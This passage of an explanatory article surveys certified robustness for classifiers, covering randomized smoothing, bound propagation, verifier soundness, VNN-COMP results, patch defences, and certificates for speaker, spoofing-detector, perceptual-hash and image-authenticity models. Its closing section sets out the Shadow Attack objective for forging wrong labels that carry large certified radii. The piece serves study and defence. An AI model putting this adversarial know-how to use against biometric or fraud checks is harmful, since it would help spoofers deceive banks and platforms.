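2. Run *F* on the copies and count the votes for each class. The class with the most votes, A, is the smoothed model's answer.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower confidence bound *pA* on the share of votes that A would get from infinitely many copies, and an upper confidence bound *pB* on the share of any other class. Careful implementations pick A from a separate batch first, because using the same votes for both purposes would bias the bound.
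4. If *pA* is greater than *pB*, certify the radius *R*:

*R* = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. It is 0 for 50% and about 2.33 for 99%. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from working out how many votes an attacker could take from A in the worst case. Say he moves the input from *x* to *x* + *δ*, a distance *r*. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so A keeps some of its votes. Nobody knows where in the cloud *F* votes for A, only that those places hold at least a share *pA* of it. The move makes points ahead, in the direction of *δ*, more likely and points behind less likely. A therefore loses most if its territory is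 everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to *δ*. (Statisticians will recognise the Neyman–Pearson lemma.)

For A's territory to hold a share *pA* of the original cloud, that boundary must stand σΦ⁻¹(*pA*) ahead of *x*. After the move, the centre of the cloud is *r* closer to the boundary, so A's share is still at least:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *r*/σ)

By the same reasoning, another class gains most if its territory lies as far ahead as possible, and its share rises to at most:

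Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + *r*/σ)

The prediction is still A if Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *r*/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + *r*/σ. Solving for *r* gives the radius. Other researchers had derived certificates from differential privacy and from Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the worst-case argument has performed best.

If σ = 0.5, *pA* ≥ 0.99 and *pB* ≤ 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.653, or about 1.16, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.326. No change to the input shorter than that can alter the smoothed model's answer. The radius falls to 0.34 with a majority of 75% to 25%, and to zero with an even split.

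The number of copies limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all *N* copies vote for A, the binomial bound that testers apply to zero successful attacks gives *pA* = α^(1/*N*), where α is the accepted chance of error. Taking 1 − *pA* as the value of *pB*, the largest possible radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/*N*)). For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1%:

| Noisy copies, all voting for A | Lower bound *pA* | Largest radius |
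|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 2.17 |

A radius of 1.16 therefore takes at least 688 copies, and more if any of them vote for another class. Beyond that, extra copies raise the cap on the radius by less and less. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation and raises the cap by just over half. The runs don't depend on one another, so many processors can share them, but certifying one picture with that many copies still means running the model 100,000 times.

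A larger σ raises the cap in proportion. It also adds more noise to the picture, so *F* makes more mistakes and the majority shrinks. Developers usually train *F* on noisy images to reduce this effect.

Larger images are harder to protect against an attacker who may change every pixel. If the attacker can shift each of *n* pixel values by up to *ε*, the total change can have a Euclidean length of up to *ε*√*n*. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, a limit of 2/255 (a shift of two levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale) corresponds to a length of 0.43. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same limit corresponds to 3.04, which is too large to certify at σ = 0.5 even with a million unanimous votes. For per-pixel limits, researchers more often use methods that analyse the network itself.

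### Bound propagation on a three-neuron network

Bound propagation calculates the range of values that each neuron can take when the input varies within the permitted region. Consider a toy spoofing detector with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and three neurons, which classifies an input as forged when its output *y* is above 0:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1

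The function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For the forged input (1, 1), *y* = 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, so the detector rejects it. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to *ε* = 0.3, so that both lie between 0.7 and 1.3. Can the attacker lower *y* to 0, so that the detector accepts the forgery?

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, carries a minimum and a maximum through each step:

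- *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 1.4 and 2.6, and so does *h*₁.
- *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.6.
- *y* is therefore at least 1.4 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.2.

The bound is below 0, so it does not certify robustness. It is too low because it combines the smallest *h*₁, which requires *x*₁ = 0.7, with the largest *h*₂, which requires *x*₁ = 1.3. No input can have both values of *x*₁.

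Linear relaxation avoids some of this loss by keeping each neuron as a formula in the inputs. Since *x*₁ + *x*₂ is always positive here, *h*₁ equals it exactly. The graph of *h*₂ has a kink, but between −0.6 and 0.6 it never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

*h*₂ ≤ ½(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.3

Putting this line into the formula for *y* gives:

*y* ≥ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ½(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.3 − 1 = ½*x*₁ + 1½*x*₂ − 1.3

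The right-hand side is smallest at (0.7, 0.7), where it equals 0.1. That is above 0, so the detector rejects the forgery whatever the attacker does within his limit.

Branch and bound gets rid of the remaining slack by splitting the problem at the kink. Where *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, *h*₂ equals *x*₁ − *x*₂, so *y* = 2*x*₂ − 1, which is at least 0.4. Where *x*₁ is smaller, *h*₂ is 0, so *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which is again at least 0.4. The true minimum is therefore 0.4. The same calculations for a general *ε* show how much the choice of method matters:

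| Method | Lower bound on *y* | Proves rejection for |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 1 − 4*ε* | *ε* below 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 − 3*ε* | *ε* below 0.33 |
| Branch and bound | 1 − 2*ε* | *ε* below 0.5 |

The detector cannot be certified at *ε* = 0.5, because the input (0.5, 0.5) gives *y* = 0 and the detector accepts the forgery. All three rows use the same detector, so a small certified radius may reflect a crude proof rather than a fragile model.

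In a deep network, looseness in one layer's bounds carries into the next, and the final bounds can become too wide to be useful. Developers counter this with certified training, which adds a penalty for loose output bounds to the usual training objective. This produces a network whose outputs are easier to bound, but it is usually less accurate on unaltered inputs.

Related methods that need less computation limit how quickly the whole network's output can change as its input changes. If no class score can change by more than *L* for each unit of distance the input moves, and the winning class leads by a margin *m*, no input change smaller than *m*/(2*L*) can overturn the result. *L* is called a Lipschitz constant. Cullen and colleagues note that these methods can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing, but that they support fewer kinds of network and often certify smaller regions.

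### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it returns "true" only for true properties, and complete if it returns "true" for every true property.

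Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete. At *ε* = 0.3 it was inconclusive on the toy detector, although the property held. Branch and bound is both sound and complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. An attack that searches for adversarial examples and returns "true" whenever it finds none would be complete but unsound, because a better attack might succeed. Soundness matters more for security, because an unsound verifier can certify a model that an attacker can fool, while an incomplete one only fails to certify some robust models.

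Complete verification takes a lot of computation because every neuron whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. The toy detector had one such neuron and two cases, and a network with 50 could have about a quadrillion. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Some complete verifiers pass the whole problem to general-purpose logic or optimisation solvers. Others use branch and bound, with linear relaxation to settle as many branches as possible without splitting them further. These verifiers can run much of the computation on graphics processors.

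Both definitions normally refer to a network computed with exact real numbers, but computers round, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A deployed network adds long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on the hardware and even vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the network in exact arithmetic and still give wrong bounds for the deployed one. They also built networks that exploit this difference, and every verifier they tested failed on them.

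### Certified accuracy on standard image sets

Recent figures for certified accuracy, the share of images with both a correct label and a proof, come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verifiers. For the 2026 edition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used certified training to produce six image classifiers that he describes as state of the art. He then ran α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, on 10,000 test images per model, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. CIFAR-10 consists of photos of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and TinyImageNet of photos of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. CNN-7 is a type of convolutional network, the classic design for images. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the results:

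| Image set | Limit *ε* per pixel value | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided at time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
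| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

These pictures are small, and a person would barely notice the changes, if at all. Even so, the better CIFAR-10 model at 2/255 is proven robust on only two images in three. Protecting against larger changes also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and the models for 8/255 misclassify more than four in ten of them.

The figures also depend on how long the verifier runs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it also has more than twice as many undecided images. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the ordinary one 72.6%, so the table doesn't show which is more robust. Across the six models, 2,994 of the 60,000 proof attempts ran out of time. Run one after another, those attempts alone would take about 35 days. Ladner and colleagues call complete verification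 a major bottleneck because it takes so long.

### The verification competition

In VNN-COMP, a case consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers run all the programs on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Most entrants in 2026 chose a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. That year's competition had 3,618 cases, with time limits totalling 147.5 hours.

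α,β-CROWN, which a team led from the University of Illinois develops, won every edition from 2021 to 2025 and won again in 2026. Its name refers to two refinements of linear relaxation. The α part adjusts the slopes of the straight lines that stand in for each kink until the final bound is as tight as possible. The β part feeds the branching decisions back into the bounds. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

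Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list results for each benchmark. These are some of α,β-CROWN's:

| Benchmark | Learned parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted by counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
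| TinyImageNet photos | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| ImageNet photos, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

The designers of several benchmarks picked difficult cases, so the shares proved are not certified accuracies. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they left out images that a basic linear relaxation could prove robust. For the vision transformers, they also left out every image for which they had found an adversarial example, which may be why the verifier refuted none of the rest.

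Verification of the aircraft networks has become much faster. When researchers first verified them, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2025, three of the seven verifiers settled all 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled every case for VGG16, the largest network in the table, but some of those cases let the attacker change only a single pixel. It left more than a third of the transformer cases undecided after 100 seconds each, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller. In the transformer cases, the attacker could change every pixel value by 1/255, and transformers contain more kinds of curved function that straight lines fit badly. The designers of these transformers had already reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible.

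For the traffic-sign networks, the verifier found a counterexample in 43 of 45 cases and proved robustness in none. These networks store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory and energy, and two of the three classified more than 95% of unaltered German signs correctly. High accuracy on unaltered signs did not indicate robustness here, though the sample is small, with three test images per network.

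Verifiers also give wrong answers. One 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 cases in which the designers had hidden a counterexample that ordinary attacks tend to miss. The verifier α,β-CROWN found all 50, NeuralSAT found 30 and returned 12 false proofs, and CORA found none and returned 18 false proofs. SobolBox, which samples a network's outputs without bounding them, gave 437 wrong answers on the main benchmarks when the organisers allowed for rounding. Its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

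Rounding led two verifiers to contradict each other on CIFAR-100. NNV returned proofs for 190 of the 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN returned counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so they disagreed on at least 19. NNV ranked first on this benchmark when the organisers required a counterexample to work exactly on their own machine, but last, with 19 penalties, when they allowed an error of one part in a million. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the same counterexample can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware. In 2026 the organisers tested all counterexamples in one fixed software environment and stopped letting those that worked only within a tolerance overturn another verifier's proof. In the longer term they want verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check.

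### Certification against patches

A printed sticker defeats the methods above because the pixels under it can change completely. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73, which exceeds the radius of 1.16 in the smoothing example. Patch certification limits where pixels can change, but not how much. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual threat model, in which an attacker can repaint one square of up to a given size, anywhere in the picture.

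Most of these defences cover part of the picture with a blank mask and classify what remains. The patch could be anywhere, so the defence tries enough masks that at least one must hide it completely. For example, a square patch covering 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture is about 32 pixels wide. With a grid of 36 overlapping masks, each 64 pixels wide, at least one mask hides the patch wherever it is. The system classifies the original picture and the 36 masked versions, and issues a warning unless all 37 labels are the same.

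Say the true label of an honest picture is "stop sign", and all 36 masked versions also get that label. The following argument then proves that no patch of the permitted size can change the label without causing a warning:

1. The attacker adds a patch somewhere.
2. One of the masks hides the whole patch. Under that mask, the patched picture and the honest one are identical, so the model labels it "stop sign".
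3. If there is no warning, the label of the patched picture agrees with the labels of all its masked versions, including that one.
4. The label of the patched picture is therefore "stop sign".

The proof holds for any patch design, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. Unlike bound propagation, it doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size or type. It also avoids the chance of error that comes with smoothing. It requires 37 runs of the model instead of one. Nine masks would also be enough, but each would have to be 96 pixels wide and would hide 18% of the picture instead of 8%, so the model would be more likely to misclassify an unaltered picture.

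The certificate guarantees that the system will detect a harmful patch, but not that it will correctly classify the sign underneath. An attacker can still trigger a warning, so the car or checkpoint needs a fallback. Certification requires the true label, so developers do it on test images before deployment. Once deployed, the system only issues warnings, and it cannot determine whether an image is a patched version of one it could have certified.

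The argument fails if even one masked version of the unaltered picture gets the wrong label. For example, one mask might hide most of the word "stop", so that the model classifies what remains as a speed limit. An attacker can put a patch there and design it to make the model classify the whole picture as that speed limit. The version with the patch masked then gets the same wrong label, and if the other masked versions do too, the system issues no warning. According to Zhou and colleagues, leading defences fail to certify about one ImageNet picture in four.

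HiCert deals with many of these pictures by also using the model's confidence, a score between 0 and 1 that comes with each label. It certifies a picture if every masked version gets either the true label or a wrong label with confidence below a set limit. When in use, it issues a warning if any masked version has a different label from the whole picture or has confidence below the limit. If an attacker adds a patch to a certified picture and the model gives it a wrong label, the mask that hides the patch still produces the same result as on the original picture. That result is either the true label, which differs from the patched picture's label, or a wrong label with confidence below the limit, so HiCert issues a warning in both cases.

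An earlier defence, PatchGuard++, instead ignored disagreement from low-confidence predictions on masked versions of a picture, which reduced false alarms but meant it could certify fewer pictures.

HiCert also covers images that the model misclassifies even before an attack. The defences ViP and PatchCensor guarantee only to detect patches that change the model's label. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cliff warning sign that a model already misclassifies as "no limit". The labels for masked versions of the image may differ and trigger a warning, but an attacker could add a patch that removes those differences and keeps the wrong label. Because the label hasn't changed, the guarantees of ViP and PatchCensor don't cover this attack.

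On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the picture, ViP's certified accuracy was 9.1 percentage points below its accuracy on unaltered pictures. HiCert reduced the gap to 0.1 points. But the gap doesn't count false alarms, so a system that issued a warning for every picture would have no gap. HiCert issues a warning for every unaltered picture that has a low-confidence masked version, and Zhou and colleagues accept that this can leave fewer pictures for automatic use. An operator therefore also needs to know the share of unaltered pictures that set off a warning, which is the counterpart of a spoofing detector's BPCER.

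## Mathematical certificates for voice, face and media-authenticity models

Most published certificates cover classifiers of everyday photos or road signs. A spoofer has to fool other models, such as a voice or face matcher, a spoofing detector, or a tool that checks whether an image is genuine. Certificates for these models are rarer, and their guarantees vary widely.

### Speaker recognition

A speaker-recognition network converts a recording into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers. When a speaker enrols, the system averages the embeddings of several recordings into a centroid. It identifies a new recording by finding the centroid nearest to its embedding. This lets the system add speakers without retraining. However, randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the class labels a network gives to noisy copies of an input, so it does not directly apply to a network that outputs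 only embeddings.

Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, had tested smoothing as a practical defence for these networks. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, turned it into a proof by averaging embeddings instead of counting votes. Let *g*(*x*) be the average embedding of many noisy copies of a recording *x*. Let *c*₁ be the nearest centroid and *c*₂ a rival's, both scaled to length 1, like the embedding of each copy. Then calculate:

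φ = ½ + ⟨*g*(*x*), *c*₁ − *c*₂⟩ / (2‖*c*₁ − *c*₂‖)

Here ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product and ‖·‖ is length. The value φ lies between 0 and 1, and it is exactly ½ when *g*(*x*) is equally far from both centroids. It can therefore play the part of the winning class's share of the vote. If an attacker changes the recording by a total length *r*, φ is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(φ) − *r*/σ), so *c*₁ remains closer than *c*₂ for any change shorter than:

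*R* = σΦ⁻¹(φ)

Suppose σ = 0.01, Anna's and Beth's centroids are 0.5 apart, and *g*(*x*) has a dot product of 0.30 with Anna's centroid and 0.20 with Beth's. Then φ is 0.6 and the radius is 0.0025.

Korzh and colleagues calculate the radius from the two nearest centroids only, which can make it too large. Suppose Carla's centroid has a dot product of 0.18 with *g*(*x*) and is 1.2 away from Anna's. It is farther from *g*(*x*) than Beth's centroid, but it gives a φ of 0.55 and a radius of only 0.0013. Some of the published radii may therefore be too large. A sound version has to calculate *R* for every enrolled speaker and keep the smallest.

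The group tested two networks with 1,118 enrolled speakers and three-second recordings. Before smoothing, ECAPA-TDNN identified 95.0% of recordings correctly and Pyannote 88.3%. Smoothing raised ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate from 0.34% to 0.89% and Pyannote's from 1.17% to 1.40%. With σ = 0.01 and up to 100,000 noisy copies, the plots of certified accuracy extend only to radii of around 0.005. The computation took about 120 seconds for ECAPA-TDNN and 30 for Pyannote, presumably per recording.

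A radius of 0.005 is tiny. A three-second recording at this sampling rate has 48,000 samples, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. Spread evenly across them, the permitted change is about 0.00002 per sample, less than one step of 16-bit audio. Pyannote withstood much larger perturbations in attack tests, though Korzh and colleagues warn that stronger attacks exist.

Another limitation is that the certificate covers identification, which means determining which enrolled person is speaking. A bank needs verification, which means checking whether a voice is close enough to one named customer's, and the result depends on a threshold rather than a rival centroid. The guarantee applies to one recording and doesn't extend to the next recording of the same person. The group acknowledges that it doesn't help against cloned voices either. A clone of Anna's voice is a new recording that resembles hers,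 and the network may place it nearest to her centroid without any added noise.

### What the noise is added to

Before passing a recording to a network, audio software usually adjusts the volume and converts the waveform into features, such as a log-mel spectrogram, which records the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band over time. A developer can add the smoothing noise before or after these steps. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) showed that this choice changes what the proof covers. The tests used spoken keywords and environmental sounds, but voice matchers and spoofing detectors often rely on the same processing.

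Smoothing certifies against changes to whatever the noise is added to, either the waveform or the features computed from it. An attacker controls the recording, and a small change to it can alter the features a lot, for instance when a faint sound is added to a nearly silent frequency band. On environmental sounds with σ = 0.02, feature smoothing certified 68.42% of clips with some positive radius, against 65.53% for waveform smoothing. On keywords it certified slightly fewer, 91.59% against 92.10%. Neither comparison shows which system is more robust, because the two radii are distances in different spaces and the same σ means a different amount of noise in each.

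Waveform radii can also be hard to compare across data sets, because the same radius can be a different fraction of the recording. With σ = 0.0025, the median radius was 0.007996 on both data sets. This is the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify at this σ, so the vote was unanimous for at least half the clips. The permitted change was about 1/16,000 of the L2 norm of a typical keyword recording (84 decibels below the signal) and 1/35,000 of that of a typical environmental one (91 decibels below). The clips had the same average loudness, and the fractions differed only because the environmental clips lasted five seconds and the keyword clips one. At σ = 0.02, the largest setting, the permitted change for keywords was still only about 1/2,000 of the norm.

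Processing the audio after adding noise also affects certified accuracy. When the software clipped every noisy sample to the range from −1 to 1, certified accuracy fell from 92.25% to 80.05% on keywords and from 68.70% to 53.70% on environmental sounds. These recordings had been scaled so that many peaks lay outside that range, and clipping changed them more than 200 times as much as the noise did. The certificate remains valid, but it covers the classifier and the clipping step together. Developers should therefore certify the same sequence of steps that the deployed product runs.

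### A voice spoofing detector

Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, address cloned voices directly. Their method, PV-VASM, gives an upper bound on how often a spoofing detector accepts clips from a particular speech generator. The tester runs the generator on many texts, perhaps with different voices and speaking rates, and records the detector's probability *Z* that each clip is genuine. The detector errs when *Z* exceeds ½. For any positive number *t*, a standard inequality gives:

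P(*Z* > ½) ≤ E[exp(*t*(*Z* − ½))]

The tester can't know the average on the right exactly, so PV-VASM estimates it from several batches of clips, takes the largest batch average and increases it by a safety margin. It then calculates the chance that this estimate is still too low, which depends on how much the values vary between clips.

The result is more like an APCER with a confidence limit than a certified radius. It describes the generator's random output, so it doesn't cover an attacker who makes 100 clips and submits the best one. The Clopper–Pearson method would also bound this error rate, using only a count of the detector's mistakes. PV-VASM also uses how confidently the detector rejected each clip, so it can sometimes give a tighter bound from the same number of clips. But it has to estimate the variation from the sample, which may not include a rare kind of clip that fools the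 detector.

Kushnir and colleagues also apply the method to individual recordings under random changes such as added noise. They describe it as suitable for "unseen" generators, meaning those not used in training the detector. However, the tester needs access to the generator, so the bound doesn't cover a criminal's private voice-cloning model.

### Perceptual hashes

Online platforms use perceptual hashes to recognise copies of known images. A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. The platform compares the hash of each upload with stored hashes and declares a match if it is similar enough to one of them. Someone re-uploading a banned image wants to avoid a match, so the attack is evasion rather than impersonation.

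In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) certify the decision to match, so they don't need class labels or rival centroids. Their system, DualShield, adds noise to both the stored picture and the upload, compares their hashes, and repeats this thousands of times. If most comparisons give a match, the usual smoothing formula gives a radius, and no change to the upload within that radius can prevent a match. DualShield also adds a small pattern to a picture before its first publication to make later copies easier to match, a step called hardening.

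The group tested eight hashes on 300 pairs of pictures each, with σ = 0.10 and 5,000 noisy pairs per certificate. Attackers with full knowledge of the system could make changes of length 40, 90 or 180. Results for five of the hashes were:

| Hash | Mean radius, smoothing only | Mean radius with hardening | Attacks that succeeded with hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimDINO | 0.218 | 0.299 | 43.7% |
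| NeuralHash | 0.169 | 0.299 | 20.6% |
| SSCD | 0.215 | 0.299 | 3.3% |
| HybridHash | 0.277 | 0.299 | 1.0% |
| C-PDQ | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0% |

The radii in the third column are nearly identical because 0.2993 is the most that 5,000 unanimous votes can certify. The radii therefore can't be used to rank the hashes, although attacks on SimDINO succeeded far more often than attacks on HybridHash. Increasing the number of noisy copies would raise the limit, but even 100,000 copies would raise it only to 0.38.

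These pictures have 786,432 pixel values, so a radius of 0.3 allows an average change of about a twelfth of one brightness level. The weakest attacks made changes more than 130 times as long as that radius, and only 0.09% of them succeeded across the eight hashes. At length 180, 30.8% succeeded. The hashes probably resist much larger changes than the proof covers, but nobody has shown how large a change they can withstand from the best possible attack.

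No attack on C-PDQ succeeded with DualShield, but in this set-up the hash matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, with or without DualShield. A certificate against evasion is of little use without the rate of false matches. The certificate also doesn't cover cropping or rotation, and DualShield can weaken protection against them. For SSCD, the share of mildly altered copies that escaped a match rose from 0.5% to 23.6% with DualShield, mainly because of cropping and rotation.

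### Faces

A face matcher also compares a similarity score with a threshold, so voting on noisy pairs could certify its decisions in the same way. Korzh and colleagues suggest face recognition as a use for their method. But published certificates for faces seem scarce. A brief search in December 2026, with one preprint-server query each for face matchers, face spoofing detectors and voice spoofing detectors, found PV-VASM but no confirmed certificate for a face spoofing detector. A wider search might find more.

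The search was inconclusive for face matchers. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) cites methods for certifying models with randomized smoothing, including one for image deformations, so a certified matcher may exist. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) discusses certified defences, but its examples are defences against patches, which are more relevant to stickers and printed glasses than to a mask that covers the whole face. Work on face spoofing detectors includes defences without proofs, such as Chen, Yang and colleagues' *AdvFAS* (2023), which uses two linked scores to distinguish faces the detector has judged correctly from those it has misjudged.

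### Images that known generators cannot reproduce

*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) uses "certification" in another sense. Its system certifies an image as authentic if none of a set of image generators can reproduce it closely. If one of them can, anyone with that generator could have made the image, so the system abstains rather than declaring it fake.

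To test an image, the system needs a caption and the generator's weights. It runs the generator backwards to find the random noise that would have produced the image, then forwards to make a reconstruction. It compares the reconstruction with the original on pixels, structure, perceptual similarity and meaning, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. A faithful reconstruction gets a low score. The system can certify an image only if it scores at or above the threshold for every generator in the set. Testing against each generator takes 11.67 seconds per image on one graphics card.

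Calibration sets each threshold so that at most 1% of the generator's own images score above it. The calibration data included 200 images from each of five generators. If two of 200 images exceed a threshold, the measured rate is 1%, but the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true rate is about 3%. A defender can easily narrow this gap by generating more images.

Conventional detectors can perform poorly when the rate of false certificates is fixed at a low level. Hashmi and colleagues found that OmniAID, the most accurate of twenty detectors, classified 93.25% of images correctly at its usual threshold. When they allowed only 1% of generated images to pass as real, it recognised almost no real images.

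The group tried three kinds of attack:

- **Faint noise.** They changed each pixel value of generated images by up to 8/255 to raise the score, then recalibrated on the results. For the generator SD3 Medium, the threshold rose only from 0.0365 to 0.038. The same limit reduced all twenty conventional detectors to below 2% accuracy.
- **Ordinary edits.** Of 24 changes such as crops, text overlays and compression, only heavy random noise took the score above the first threshold, at 0.0366. It stayed below the second.
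- **Search.** They made 100 images from one prompt, which took 19.5 minutes to score, and optimised the best. Its score rose from 0.0148 to 0.0154.

The last result is reassuring only for that prompt. If 1% of a generator's images pass, an attacker who makes 100 independent images has a 63% chance that at least one passes. Complex scenes are usually harder to reconstruct, so an attacker could choose prompts that produce them. Hashmi and colleagues concede that splicing, screenshots and edits by other software may push generated content over the threshold, and that nobody can list all such changes for calibration.

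To see how much content remains certifiable, they scored 3,000 Reddit images with SD3 Medium and applied the thresholds of five generators to those scores:

| Threshold calibrated for | Threshold | Images above it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 0.015 | 1,116 |
| FLUX.1 Dev (2024) | 0.035 | 79 |
| SD3.5 Medium (2024) | 0.0365 | 64 |
| SD3 Medium (2024) | 0.0365 | 61 |
| FLUX.1 Dev with a realism add-on | 0.038 | 55 |

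The percentage fell from 37.2% to about 2% because the thresholds rose, and they rose because more of the newer generators' own images reconstructed poorly. As a result, fewer images can be certified at a 1% error rate. The fall doesn't show that the newer generators can reproduce the images no longer counted, because only SD3 Medium was used to try. The Reddit collection also included AI art, so the percentages are not shares of genuine photographs.

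The guarantee covers only the generators and attacks used in calibration. Unlike a proof over a region, the 1% is a measured rate for images like those in the calibration sample. Images from a private generator outside the set may pass. Each certificate therefore lists its generators, thresholds and date, and the defender has to recheck it when a new generator appears. A bank also faces a simpler problem, since the system could correctly certify a stolen photo of the customer as authentic.

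## What mathematical certificates leave open

A correct mathematical certificate can still leave a system open to fraud. It shows that a model's answer stays the same under small changes to the input, but a bank checking a selfie needs to know whether the selfie is genuine. The model's answer to a forged input can also be certified, and most forgeries lie far outside the certified region around any genuine input. In addition, most proofs assume exact arithmetic, which deployed programs don't use.

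### Forged inputs with certificates

An operator could reject labels with a small certified radius, because adversarial examples often lie just across the boundary between two classes and so should have small radii. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed the Shadow Attack to defeat this filter by producing a wrong label with a large radius.

The Shadow Attack drops the usual limit on the length of the change *δ* and instead penalises changes that a person would notice:

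maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*) − λ₁*C*(*δ*) − λ₂*TV*(*δ*) − λ₃*D*(*δ*)

*L* is the model's error on the altered picture. *C* measures the average change in each colour channel, *TV* (total variation) measures how abruptly the change varies between neighbouring pixels, and *D* measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the strength of each penalty. The resulting change is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, which can look natural even when its Euclidean length is large.

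Against randomized smoothing, the attacker also needs most of the noisy copies to vote for the same wrong class. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore adjusted *δ* over 300 steps to make 400 noisy copies look, on average, more like a chosen wrong class. They repeated this for other wrong classes and kept the best result. In one example, the smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and certified a large radius. The average radii were:

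| Image set | Noise σ | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
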